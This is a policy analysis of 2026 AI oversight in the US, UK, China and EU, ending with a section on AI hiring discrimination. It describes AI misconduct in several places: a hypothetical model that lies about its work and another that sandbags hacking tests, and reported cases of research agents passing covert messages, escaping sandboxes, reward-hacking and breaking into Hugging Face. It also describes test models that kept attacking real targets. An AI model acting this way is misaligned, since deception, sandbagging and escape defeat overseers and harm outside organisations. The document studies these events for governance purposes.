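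## What did oversight cover once US security officials took the lead in 2026?

CAISI's remit narrowed for several reasons, so its record is a poor guide to what security officials do when they lead oversight. They have led it since June 2026, when the White House asked the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to design a new testing scheme. In October, the White House put the intelligence chief in charge of AI policy more widely.

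### Executive Order 14409 step by step

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Section 3 of the text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a way of examining powerful models before release. The scheme has four steps:

1. The treasury secretary, the NSA's director (acting for the defence secretary) and the head of CISA (acting for the homeland security secretary) build a classified set of tests of how well a model can hack. They consult the head of NIST and several White House officials.
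2. They set a threshold on those tests, and a model above it is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes the decision after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", outside organisations that the company and the government choose together.
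4. The developer can also refuse. Section 3 rules out any compulsory licence or approval for releasing a model.

The order covers a model only if it is good at hacking. A model that could coach a novice through making a nerve agent would not be covered if it hacked poorly, even though security agencies have always worried about chemical weapons. The order is therefore narrower than a security mission needs to be, and narrower than the lists of risks that ministers gave AISI and CAISI in 2025. The focus on hacking is probably a response to recent events. In April, Anthropic had announced that its new model, Mythos, was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release publicly, and the local news site KQ2 describes a change of mood in Washington around that time.

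The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes the order as continuing a shift from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to protecting AI from outside threats. It warns that the scheme could miss risks if big developers decline to take part, officials draw the criteria too narrowly, or 30 days is too short. The order provided no new money.

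In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Merve Hickok (2026), who runs the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy, argued that the order deals only with cyber risks. It leaves out privacy, civil liberties and public safety, even though it gives an intelligence agency early access to systems trained on huge amounts of data about ordinary people. Hickok accepted that a secret benchmark stops adversaries from learning which attacks the government can detect, but objected that the order doesn't require even an unclassified summary for Congress, whereas regulators of medicines and cars work from published criteria. A few days later, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments, which Hickok took as confirmation of these concerns.

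The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected instead that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, so nobody outside the agency has the expertise and access to catch a mistake. It proposed using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and because their contracts limit outside work, they wouldn't depend on AI companies for income. Using them would make the hacking tests more trustworthy but wouldn't add tests for other risks. Of the two critics, only Hickok asked for a wider scheme.

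### A model that deceives its testers but can't hack

Suppose the NSA's benchmark has 100 hacking tasks and the threshold is 60. Both numbers are invented, since the real ones are secret.

| Model | Hacking tasks solved | Conduct during tests | Result under the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | Honest | Covered, with up to 30 days of government access |
| B | 20 | Lies about what it has done in a third of runs | Not covered |
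| C | 30, though it could solve 75 | Fails tasks on purpose | Not covered, unless testers notice |

Model B might be an office assistant that reports finishing work it never did and deletes the records when someone checks. NSA staff might catch it lying while they ran the benchmark. They could warn the company, but under section 3 the lying would not be a reason to examine the model further, and the company could release it the next day.

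B is still worth testing because developers reuse training methods, and its successor might keep the dishonesty and gain the hacking skills. Deception is also easier to study in a model that is bad at it. Defenders of the order could reply that testers' time is short and that B isn't very dangerous, since a model that can't hack would struggle to escape.

Model C is a problem even for a government that cares only about hacking, because its deception distorts the measurement used to decide whether to examine it. A purely cyber-security benchmark therefore depends on some alignment research, such as AISI's work on detecting sandbagging. The NSA may well have thought of this, but the classification makes it impossible to know.

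### Steerable and controllable, for the government's own AI

Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum on how the armed forces and intelligence agencies should use AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) mostly directs them to adopt it faster, but it also requires every system they adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives, and controllability as the ability to monitor what a system does and take corrective action.

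Those definitions come close to what researchers mean by alignment and control. The memorandum also told agencies to prioritise research on these qualities, and gave the NSA and the director of national intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security. So the same agencies that set a threshold covering only hacking for commercial models were under orders that same week to study whether their own models would follow instructions.

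If the Pentagon wanted to buy Model B, its testers should reject it, because nobody could rely on what it reported. A hospital or a bank could buy the same model without any government test. Security officials recognised misalignment as a problem for their own missions, where an unreliable system could get soldiers killed, but didn't extend that concern to everyone else.

The memorandum's idea of control also includes control over suppliers. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify a system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of Claude is the obvious background. Commanders have good reason to want this rule, but it could weaken a safeguard, because a developer that found a model it had sold to the military behaving dangerously would need the government's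 permission to switch it off.

The memorandum also forbids the agencies to use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", to censor speech or to embed ideological bias. Critics of the June order might have welcomed these civil liberties promises in a security document, but the promises do not limit surveillance that is already legal.

### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

The government's most drastic action against an AI model in 2026 came ten days after the June order but used none of the procedures that order set up. On 12 June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreign person, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't immediately tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 became publicly available again on 30 June.

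*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes the 24 hours before Lutnick's letter. Security researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way round the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. It is unclear whether anyone independent checked the finding. Anthropic complained that the letter didn't give details of the security concern.

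Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Lawyers doubt that it applies, because a foreigner who types a question to a model on an American server doesn't take the software out of the country. One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June. In August, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026) announced a letter from five Democratic senators about the episode and the government's secret standards. According to CyberScoop, a cyber-security news site, lawmakers conceded that the security concerns might have been real but warned that "even justifiable interventions can create broader harm" when officials improvise the rules.

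Rasser wants Congress to create an agency for AI security reviews, with legal powers for emergencies and protection against capture by industry. He thinks the lack of such an agency allowed one company's unchecked claim about another's product to determine what the public could use.

The withdrawal was a response to possible misuse, meaning what a person could get the model to do by getting round its safeguards. It shows that the government could act within a day when it saw a security problem, even without a statute written for AI and despite its dislike of regulation. In the following weeks, incidents involving one of the same models gave the government a different kind of problem.

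### The framework nobody can read

According to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), officials met their deadline at the start of August to finish a testing framework, which they designed to measure whether models could carry out cyber-attacks. On 4 August they presented it at the White House to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it. The officials don't plan to publish it.

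Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, pieced together the rulebook's contents from people familiar with the process and other reports. A covered model must be closed-source, perform at the state of the art and present national security risks, though officials hadn't clearly defined the last two conditions. "National security risks" sounds broader than hacking, and an official might use the phrase to examine a deceptive model. Companies would hand over models nearly ready to launch, and a mixed group of officials would review them.

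Two of the reported terms would leave important gaps in oversight of misalignment. First, the framework seems to exclude open-weight models, including the best Chinese ones. In a letter about CAISI, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) wrote that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had escaped a testing environment in August, a few weeks after its release. Second, the framework covers models close to launch, so it would miss models that a company uses only internally. Another reported term might help a little with internal use, because officials would keep a submitted model in a high-security environment during the review, for a month at most, and limit access by the company's own staff.

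Critics raised different objections. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable AI rules, objected that a rulebook known only to technology companies can't protect the public. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, called the scheme a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Participation was voluntary, but after June a company might reasonably have feared what would happen if it refused. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-sponsors a bill to put a civilian agency in charge, said AI governance shouldn't be "buried inside the national security apparatus".

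### The summer's break-outs

Before officials briefed the companies on 4 August, AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems without anyone asking them to. The largest incident involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces most of the activity to an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

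OpenAI was running the model on very hard hacking exercises in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. From May, during training, agents that should have worked alone left messages for one another in a shared software store, and some found ways onto the internet. By July they were dividing up the work and calling themselves a "swarm". They broke into Hugging Face while looking for solutions to their exercises. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI.

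Some agents noticed that their actions were probably unauthorised and carried on. Many already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed the marking system would reject it, so the later break-ins gained them nothing. OpenAI calls the conduct misaligned and blames four patterns: cheating to earn a reward, persisting with tasks that looked impossible, communicating without permission, and taking on one another's goals. Such cheating had become more frequent during one of the model's training runs, and the training then reinforced it.

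According to OpenAI, its security team began investigating on 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed the software store. The team closed a known route of attack, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the store, which also wiped messages the agents had left. Another team had seen agents leaving messages in May, but the people handling the July response didn't grasp what that meant, and testing resumed. By 8 July the agents had found a new way to leave messages, and within a week they were inside Hugging Face. This matters for security-led oversight because the security team treated the problem as a flaw in the system, when the cause was what the agents were trying to do.

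Security monitoring also ended the episode. On 19 July an alert about unusual use of credentials led investigators to the agents, which OpenAI connected to the Hugging Face attack the next day. A government body with the same strengths and blind spots would probably be good at noticing that something had gone wrong but slow to understand why.

Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found six that had reached the real systems of three organisations, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company had told its models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access, so they mostly assumed the real targets were part of the exercise. Anthropic judged this closer to an operational failure than to misalignment.

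That conclusion is convenient for the developer and only partly persuasive. The developer's older model, Opus 4.7, continued in all four of its runs after recognising that the target was real. Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. The newest model stopped when it realised the target was real, but it had already broken in. Meta disclosed a similar case in August, which its testing contractor, Irregular, also attributed to a misconfigured environment.

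The incidents therefore include misalignment at OpenAI, and elsewhere accidents with some misaligned conduct mixed in. None involved a hostile person.

The contrast with June is sharper for Mythos 5. Lutnick had restricted it over a jailbreak that might let people misuse it, but the Commerce Department doesn't appear to have used the same power after Anthropic and AISI reported what the model had done on its own. There may be a decent reason. Both sets of testers had removed safeguards, and Anthropic says the safeguards on the version it sells would have blocked the behaviour. An official could fairly decide that the July findings posed less danger to the public than a working jailbreak.

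### What officials did next

House Democrats reacted before the White House did. On 10 August, they wrote to Anthropic and OpenAI asking how the companies' systems had escaped and calling for hearings, according to Reuters' *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026). Twenty-nine of them signed the letter to OpenAI.

Section 4 of the June order told the Justice Department to prioritise cases against people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. That priority covers deliberate hacking, but nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face, and criminal hacking laws generally depend on intent. Lawmakers and legal experts have argued over whether to handle such cases under the main US computer-crime law, the FTC's rules or new legislation. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, concludes that existing law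 may have no clear-cut answer.

In late September, Trump hosted AI executives and announced that they had signed a voluntary accord under which, according to Fortune, the industry would effectively police itself. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that the accord is between the White House and six frontier developers, and that industry leaders might be allowed to set up their own organisation for safety and security standards. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but it isn't legally binding.

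Clayton's task force followed in October, and the 120-day period in its charter ends on 12 February 2027. Stan reports that Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, will run a working group on the accord, while Emil Michael of the Pentagon will build a system for companies to give early warning of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other issues". The leaders warned about late reports but didn't announce a penalty for them.

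The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Filling in a government form isn't hacking, and the June benchmark wouldn't have measured a model's readiness to do it. The choice of case shows that the officials were interested in what an AI system had done without proper authority.

Gold says the group's approach is to use current law to make AI companies behave responsibly. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson's seat is important to that approach because the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, while the director of national intelligence has no general power to fine companies. The FTC could pursue a developer that misled customers about how its models behave, or perhaps one whose careless testing harmed another business. It isn't yet clear whether Ferguson will use his seat for such cases, for ordinary consumer complaints, or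 mainly to attend meetings.

### Blind to misalignment, or late to it?

The narrow cyber mandate may be only part of the reason oversight missed misalignment in 2026. The June order would have let Model B through. The August framework tested hacking ability, even though officials had by then heard about the Hugging Face attack. A hacking threshold could have caught the model that led the attack, which was probably an excellent hacker, but the framework's reported terms wouldn't have covered it because OpenAI had no plans to release it. In this respect, the designers were thinking about customers misusing a finished product, not about a model that might cause harm inside the laboratory.

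The other reading is that security officials took up misalignment once it looked like an intrusion. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, eleven days before the framework was due, leaving little time to redesign it. Within three months, an intelligence chief was leading a group that demanded reports of rogue behaviour and had asked science advisers to study "model control and accountability". The same month, the NSA helped publish the guidance on control incidents. A civilian regulator might not have moved faster.

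The second reading fits the later evidence better, but much of the first still holds. Officials first encountered the problem in its most familiar form, a break-in with a victim, and their new arrangements still depend on a visible incident. Companies must also notice an incident before they can report it. Only "other issues" in Michael's list would cover a model that lied to its testers or quietly sabotaged research without touching anyone else's network.

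Concern about how AI models behave can easily narrow to national security, as two senators' letters show. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican who chairs a cyber-security subcommittee, wrote to Clayton and the president's science adviser on 13 October about "tens of thousands of incidents" of models escaping test environments, evading monitoring and taking other unexpected actions. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, they wanted safety and security standards, a properly funded CAISSI and independent testing, but they described the purpose of the testing as finding serious national security risks.

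The senators' second letter to Clayton, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) published on 17 November, is mostly about defending networks. They call for a national competition to find and repair software flaws with AI. They describe misalignment as a hazard of these defensive tools, because an agent that repairs software might also exceed its instructions or conceal unauthorised activity. The senators want NIST to write standards that make agents' behaviour explainable and open to independent testing. That would be useful alignment work, but they ask for it only for agents used in cyber-defence.

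They also mention a test in which Qwen, a Chinese model, tried to connect to a server in China without permission, but they add that this doesn't prove malice. Their October letter had named OpenAI and Anthropic, so their concern about misconduct isn't limited to foreign models.

Some of the gaps come from hostility to regulation, which explains why the June scheme is voluntary and the accord has no legal force. A civilian agency under the same president would probably have faced the same limits. The security mission better explains why officials measured hacking and kept the results secret. Rasser's proposal and Trahan's bill would both replace improvised arrangements with an agency created by law, but they differ over whether security should define the agency's job.

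The task force could still settle which reading is right. If its work on model control leads to tests of how models behave before release, including models that companies keep for themselves, security officials will be overseeing more than intrusions. But if "accountability" means a deadline for reporting break-ins to the government, Model B will still reach the public without anyone in government having examined it.

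## Do security bodies pay less attention to loss of control than civilian ones?

American security officials began demanding reports of runaway AI only after agents had broken into other organisations, but the record elsewhere doesn't strongly support the idea that security bodies notice loss of control later than civilian ones. Between July and October 2025, well before those break-ins, a British spy chief, China's cyber-security standards committee and the civilian European Commission all warned about AI that escapes human control. The Commission is ahead mainly because it has a law that lets it fine companies.

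### What Britain's spy chiefs have said

Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic intelligence agency, MI5, devoted most of his annual speech on 16 October 2025 to terrorists and to Russia, Iran and China. Near the end of the speech, published as *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025* (McCallum, 2025), he said MI5 also had to study future risks from "autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". He added that AI might never mean people harm, but that it would be reckless to ignore the harm it could do.

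Wilson's account of agencies gives no reason to expect this warning from a spy agency, because MI5's critical task is to catch people with hostile intentions and McCallum was describing a danger that might involve no hostile intent. But he announced no staff, money or tests to deal with it. The AI harms he described as already happening were all misuse, such as would-be terrorists researching weapons and states manipulating elections.

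A year later, on 13 October 2026, McCallum announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre inside MI5, which draws on experts from AISI, the National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre, according to *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (Constantin, 2026). MI5 already had similar centres for terrorism and state threats. McCallum said the new one would "separate the bluster from the realities" and give the government "a single version of the truth".

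Of the ways people could misuse AI, the MI5 chief worried most about terrorists developing bioweapons, according to Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026), but he also called AI a risk in itself. He said people had no experience of facing an actor "smarter than we are". It's unclear how the centre will divide its time between people who misuse AI and AI that acts without anyone's instructions.

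The centre could help or hurt work on loss of control. AISI's researchers gain a route to ministers through an agency whose warnings ministers take seriously. But AISI has only about a hundred technical staff, so each expert it lends to MI5 leaves fewer to run its own tests. Having a single official assessment also makes any blind spot more harmful. If the centre's analysts wrote mostly about bioweapons, ministers might not hear a competing view from another department.

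Blaise Metreweli, who heads Britain's foreign intelligence agency, MI6, has been more direct. She told the Doha Forum on 5 December 2026 that the world needed mechanisms to ensure AI capabilities "don't surge beyond our ability to oversee or control them", according to ABC News' *British spy chief warns of AI peril and cyber disruption ahead* (2026). She urged developers to open their laboratories to testing and said no nation could make the technology safe alone.

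In securitization theory's terms, Metreweli was speaking for humanity rather than for Britain, which is surprising in a spy chief. But she may have been following government policy, because her prime minister, Andy Burnham, had made human control of AI a theme of Britain's G20 presidency. McCallum's 2025 remarks are better evidence of security officials' own views, because he made them a year before Burnham took up the subject.

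The British government is also considering legal duties. Ministers said they would explore strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and related rules to protect essential services, such as hospitals and utilities, from loss of control, and would look at how organisations could report near misses (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 12 October 2026). AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre are working out how to respond to a serious incident involving AI agents, which could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually plan for.

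None of this binds anyone yet. Narayan, the AI minister, told developers not to release a system if they couldn't control its risks, but that is only a request. Using a cyber-security bill may also, oddly, put the duty on operators rather than developers. The Cabinet Office mentions working out the details with "the operators who would need to deliver them", which suggests that a hospital, for example, would have to prepare for a runaway agent while the company that trained it might have no new obligation.

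### An American committee and an American bill

Before the 2026 break-ins, the US Congress gave the Pentagon the small duty of setting up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee of senior defence officials. The requirement is in the defence authorisation law for fiscal 2026, enacted on 18 December 2025. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025), a news report on the draft, described the members as "top brass". The committee had to be set up by 1 April 2026, and it must meet every quarter and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, according to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

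The committee's tasks are to forecast AI development, assess adversaries' progress, analyse threats, write policies to reduce risk and plan for advanced systems, according to the legal-affairs site Lawfare. Loss of control could come under several of these, but Congress did not make it a separate task, as it did adversaries' progress. Another section of the law requires the NSA's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states.

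Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold explain in a legal commentary on the law that the committee's policies will cover how the Pentagon evaluates and governs advanced AI. Those policies could be useful, since the Pentagon may one day depend on very capable systems, but they won't bind companies that sell to everyone else. Basumallik and colleagues also note that many of the law's nearly two dozen AI provisions are meant to speed up adoption. It isn't clear whether the Pentagon met the April deadline or how much it is spending on the committee.

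The US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill introduced on 29 September by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, goes much further. It would create a testing programme in the Energy Department, which runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons and also does much civilian science. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day.

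The Senate bill would cover any model whose training used more than 10²⁶ calculations, whether or not it can hack. The imaginary office assistant that lies to its testers but can't hack would escape examination under the June 2026 order, but officials would test it under the bill if its training passed that threshold. Its lies would count as "scheming behavior", which the bill defines as deceiving designers or operators, including by hiding capabilities. Failing hacking tests on purpose would therefore count too.

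The bill defines a loss-of-control scenario too broadly. The definition includes any case where a system "behaves contrary to its instruction", so a chatbot that replied in English after a user asked for French could qualify. Officials would have to narrow this or handle a very large number of trivial incidents. The bill also describes the tests in terms of attackers, requiring testers to match or exceed real-world jailbreaking techniques and to have expertise comparable to that of "sophisticated malicious actors". Such tests show what a person can make a model do. However, the programme would also have to estimate how likely each model is to cause an incident, which should lead testers to study the model's own behaviour as well.

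The programme would also track concerns about civil liberties and labour protections, as well as national security, according to Senator Hawley's office in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025). Legislators can therefore give a broad mandate to a department with a large security role.

But the bill has no funding clause, so the department would need to pay for staff from its existing budget or ask Congress for more money. The Senate sent the bill to its commerce committee the day it was introduced, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, a page that tracks the bill, lists no later action. If the bill passed, the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

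### China's cyber-security officials

China is a useful comparison because cyber-security bodies wrote its main official guide to AI risks, the AI Safety Governance Framework. The national standards committee on cyber-security adopted version 2.0 on 15 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Governance Framework*. The committee worked on it with the country's computer emergency response centre, and the internet regulator published it.

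In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Sheehan and Singer (2025) see growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models in the new version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework. So Chinese cyber-security officials were giving loss of control more attention ten months before the break-ins at Hugging Face. The regulator's statement also calls for governance that crosses borders and for everyone to share AI's benefits, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

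The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a committee on one can take up the other while keeping its name. Chinese officials also want AI to be "controllable", a word they have long used for technology that foreign suppliers can't cut off. A Chinese text on controllable AI may therefore be partly about independence from American companies.

The framework recommends technical measures for each stage of an AI system's life, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, but it is guidance and carries no fines. China's internet regulator already makes companies register public chatbots, so it could make these measures mandatory. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. The essay carries political weight but isn't binding.

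### Europe's code and its first inquiries

The European Commission, the EU's civilian executive, has connected loss of control to legal duties. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, lists four risks that developers of the most powerful models should always assess: loss of control, cyber-attacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The code defines loss of control roughly as people no longer being able to reliably direct, change or shut down a model. Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires these developers to assess and reduce serious risks whether or not they sign.

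The Act's rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later. In October 2026, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the office was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that escaped that summer. Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), reported that the office had judged the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Officials in Britain and the United States still depend mostly on companies to volunteer such information.

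The questions sound rather like those a cyber-security agency would ask. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said they addressed issues "such as security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Her examples don't include how the companies trained the agents or why the agents attacked. External evaluation could cover the agents' conduct, and the full requests may cover more than her summary does. Still, it seems a civilian overseer can also focus first on the break-in and only later on its cause.

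It may also lack the authority to go further. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The Act exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, and OpenAI's agents ran mostly on an internal model that the company never meant to release. Security officials wrote the American testing framework of August 2026, but it seems to have the same gap.

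By 6 December the Commission was still "currently assessing" the companies' replies (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Formal proceedings could open in December or slip into January (Faisal 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, citing Bloomberg). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million, and would be €600 million for a company with turnover of €20 billion.

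### Agency type, or something else?

| Overseer | Words on loss of control | Duties in force | Money, tests or enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI5 (security) | Speeches in October 2025 and October 2026 | None on companies | Assessment centre, budget not announced |
| British ministers, with AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre (mixed) | Founding paper of 2023, press release of October 2026 | None, though ministers are considering some | AISI's tests, from a budget of £66 million a year |
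| Pentagon committee (security) | At most implied in its general tasks | Quarterly meetings, report due 31 January 2027 | Budget unclear |
| Energy Department under the Senate bill (mixed) | Detailed definitions, September 2025 | None, because the bill isn't law | None |
| Chinese cyber-security bodies (security) | Framework of September 2025 | None in the framework | Unclear |
| European Commission (civilian) | Code of July 2025 | AI Act duties on developers | Questions to two companies, but no formal case by 6 December 2026 |

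These cases don't suggest that security officials are unaware of loss of control. The Commission's code came out only two months before the Chinese framework and three months before McCallum's speech. Civilian officials have a clearer lead in turning concern into duties, and their legal powers explain much of that. MI5 can't tell a company how to train its models, and the Pentagon committee makes policy for its own department. But CAISI, a civilian body, also depends on companies' consent.

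The United States is a partial exception, since the Commerce Department found a legal power to use over the suspected jailbreak of Anthropic's models in June 2026 but apparently didn't use it over the later break-ins. The Commission has moved slowly, but its first inquiries under the new rules have been about loss of control. This contrast is the best evidence here that a security focus distorts priorities, because a lack of legal power can't fully explain the American choice. However, the Commerce Department is a civilian agency that was acting on a security concern, so the mission seems to have mattered more than the type of agency.

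Recent incidents probably explain much of the timing. McCallum's centre, the British work on near misses and the European inquiries all came after July 2026. But it is hard to know whether an incident or new powers prompted the European inquiries, because the Commission's enforcement powers began less than two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face on 21 July. If the AI Office also questions developers with no known break-out, that would suggest it is doing more than reacting to publicised incidents.

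A body's ability to work on loss of control also depends on its technical staff. AISI employs people who study how models behave, whereas MI5 has to borrow them. More speeches about loss of control would be weak evidence that a security agency was working on it, because the agency's head can warn about the risk without having alignment researchers to test models for it.

Six cases are too few to separate these explanations, especially as only one overseer is clearly civilian. The Commission differs from MI5 in its legal powers and political masters as well as its mission, and any of these could account for the inquiries. The sample is also biased. Most cases were included because officials had said something about loss of control, so they can't show what a typical security agency thinks. Secrecy biases the comparison the other way, because MI5 or the Pentagon could be doing serious work that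 outsiders can't see.

Washington and Brussels offer one fairly close comparison, because both are dealing with the same two companies over the same incidents. American officials have asked for early warnings and corrective action under a non-binding accord. If the Commission opens a case and demands to know how OpenAI's training encouraged its agents to cheat, it will have required more explanation of the cause than American officials publicly have. If it asks only for stronger test environments, the civilian body will have treated the problem much as a cyber-security agency would.

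## Who deals with consumer harm, discrimination and civil liberties instead?

Few people expect a security body to deal with domestic harms. Defenders of security-led oversight can argue that a spy agency should not judge whether a bank lends fairly, and that Britain and the United States already have regulators for that. British ministers made a version of this argument when they assigned bias to other programmes. The argument holds only if those regulators have the staff and the will to act, which is easiest to check by following particular people through the system.

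### A job applicant rejected by software

Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply to a company whose AI system screens CVs, and the system passes 200 of the men and 140 of the women to a human recruiter. It learned to favour men, without being told to, from the CVs of the company's past hires, most of whom were men. A woman it rejects gets a polite email and has no reason to suspect discrimination.

American law has covered this kind of case since the early 1970s through the doctrine of disparate impact, which can make an employer liable for a practice that looks neutral but shuts out one group without good reason. Federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a group's pass rate as evidence of a problem if it is below four-fifths of the most successful group's. Here the rates are 28% and 40%, a ratio of 0.7, so the employer would have to show that the system measures something the job requires.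 The applicant could still win by pointing to an equally good method with a smaller gap.

*A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) calls civil rights law one of the few existing ways to hold employers accountable for automated hiring. Until 2025, Burrows chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces that law. The EEOC can make an employer hand over information early, which private lawyers can't do, according to Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication. The woman in the example needs the employer's figures to have a case.

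In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. That September the EEOC told its staff to close nearly all pending charges that rested only on unintentional discrimination, according to Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers’ Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025). Workers received letters giving them 90 days to sue on their own. According to the law firm Seyfarth's annual review, *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the agency also withdrew its advice on AI tools and disabled applicants and cut the jobs of many statisticians and labour economists, whose work disparate-impact cases depend on.

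The EEOC went further in July 2026, when its commissioners voted 2–1 to propose ending the yearly reports in which larger employers give the sex and race of their workers. The EEOC has used those reports to set priorities and inform some investigations, according to *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (Olson and Savage, 2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that by October the agency had sent the White House a proposal to scrap its decades-old guidelines on hiring tests. The four-fifths rule comes from those guidelines.

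The administration has a principled argument for this. The Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that the guidelines were unconstitutional because they pushed employers into racial discrimination. An employer who fears a claim over its hiring figures might hire by race to improve them. On the department's reading, an employer need only show that a hiring tool is reasonable, useful or serves a valid business purpose. The applicant must prove which practice caused the gap and name an alternative that works equally well. Proving the cause would be very hard with software that weighs thousands of details in a CV, since even its maker may not know which ones caused the gap. Burrows replies that the law forbids only unjustified gaps and protects workers of every race and sex.

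The Justice Department's opinion doesn't bind courts, and applicants can still bring private claims and claims under state law, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). In *Mobley v. Workday*, a rejected applicant alleged that Workday's hiring software screened out older people. In May 2025, a federal judge in California let the age claim go forward on behalf of others too. The EEOC had filed a brief supporting the applicant's right to sue in 2024, when it still pursued such cases.

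The EEOC still pursues intentional discrimination, which its June 2026 plan calls inherently more egregious, according to K&L Gates' *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission Releases Revised National Enforcement Plan* (2026). In 2023 it won $365,000 from a tutoring company whose software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. A person had written those limits into the program, so the EEOC could bring the same case today. It would be much less likely to bring a case like the CV reader's, even though modern AI systems usually discriminate the way the CV reader does, through patterns learned from data.

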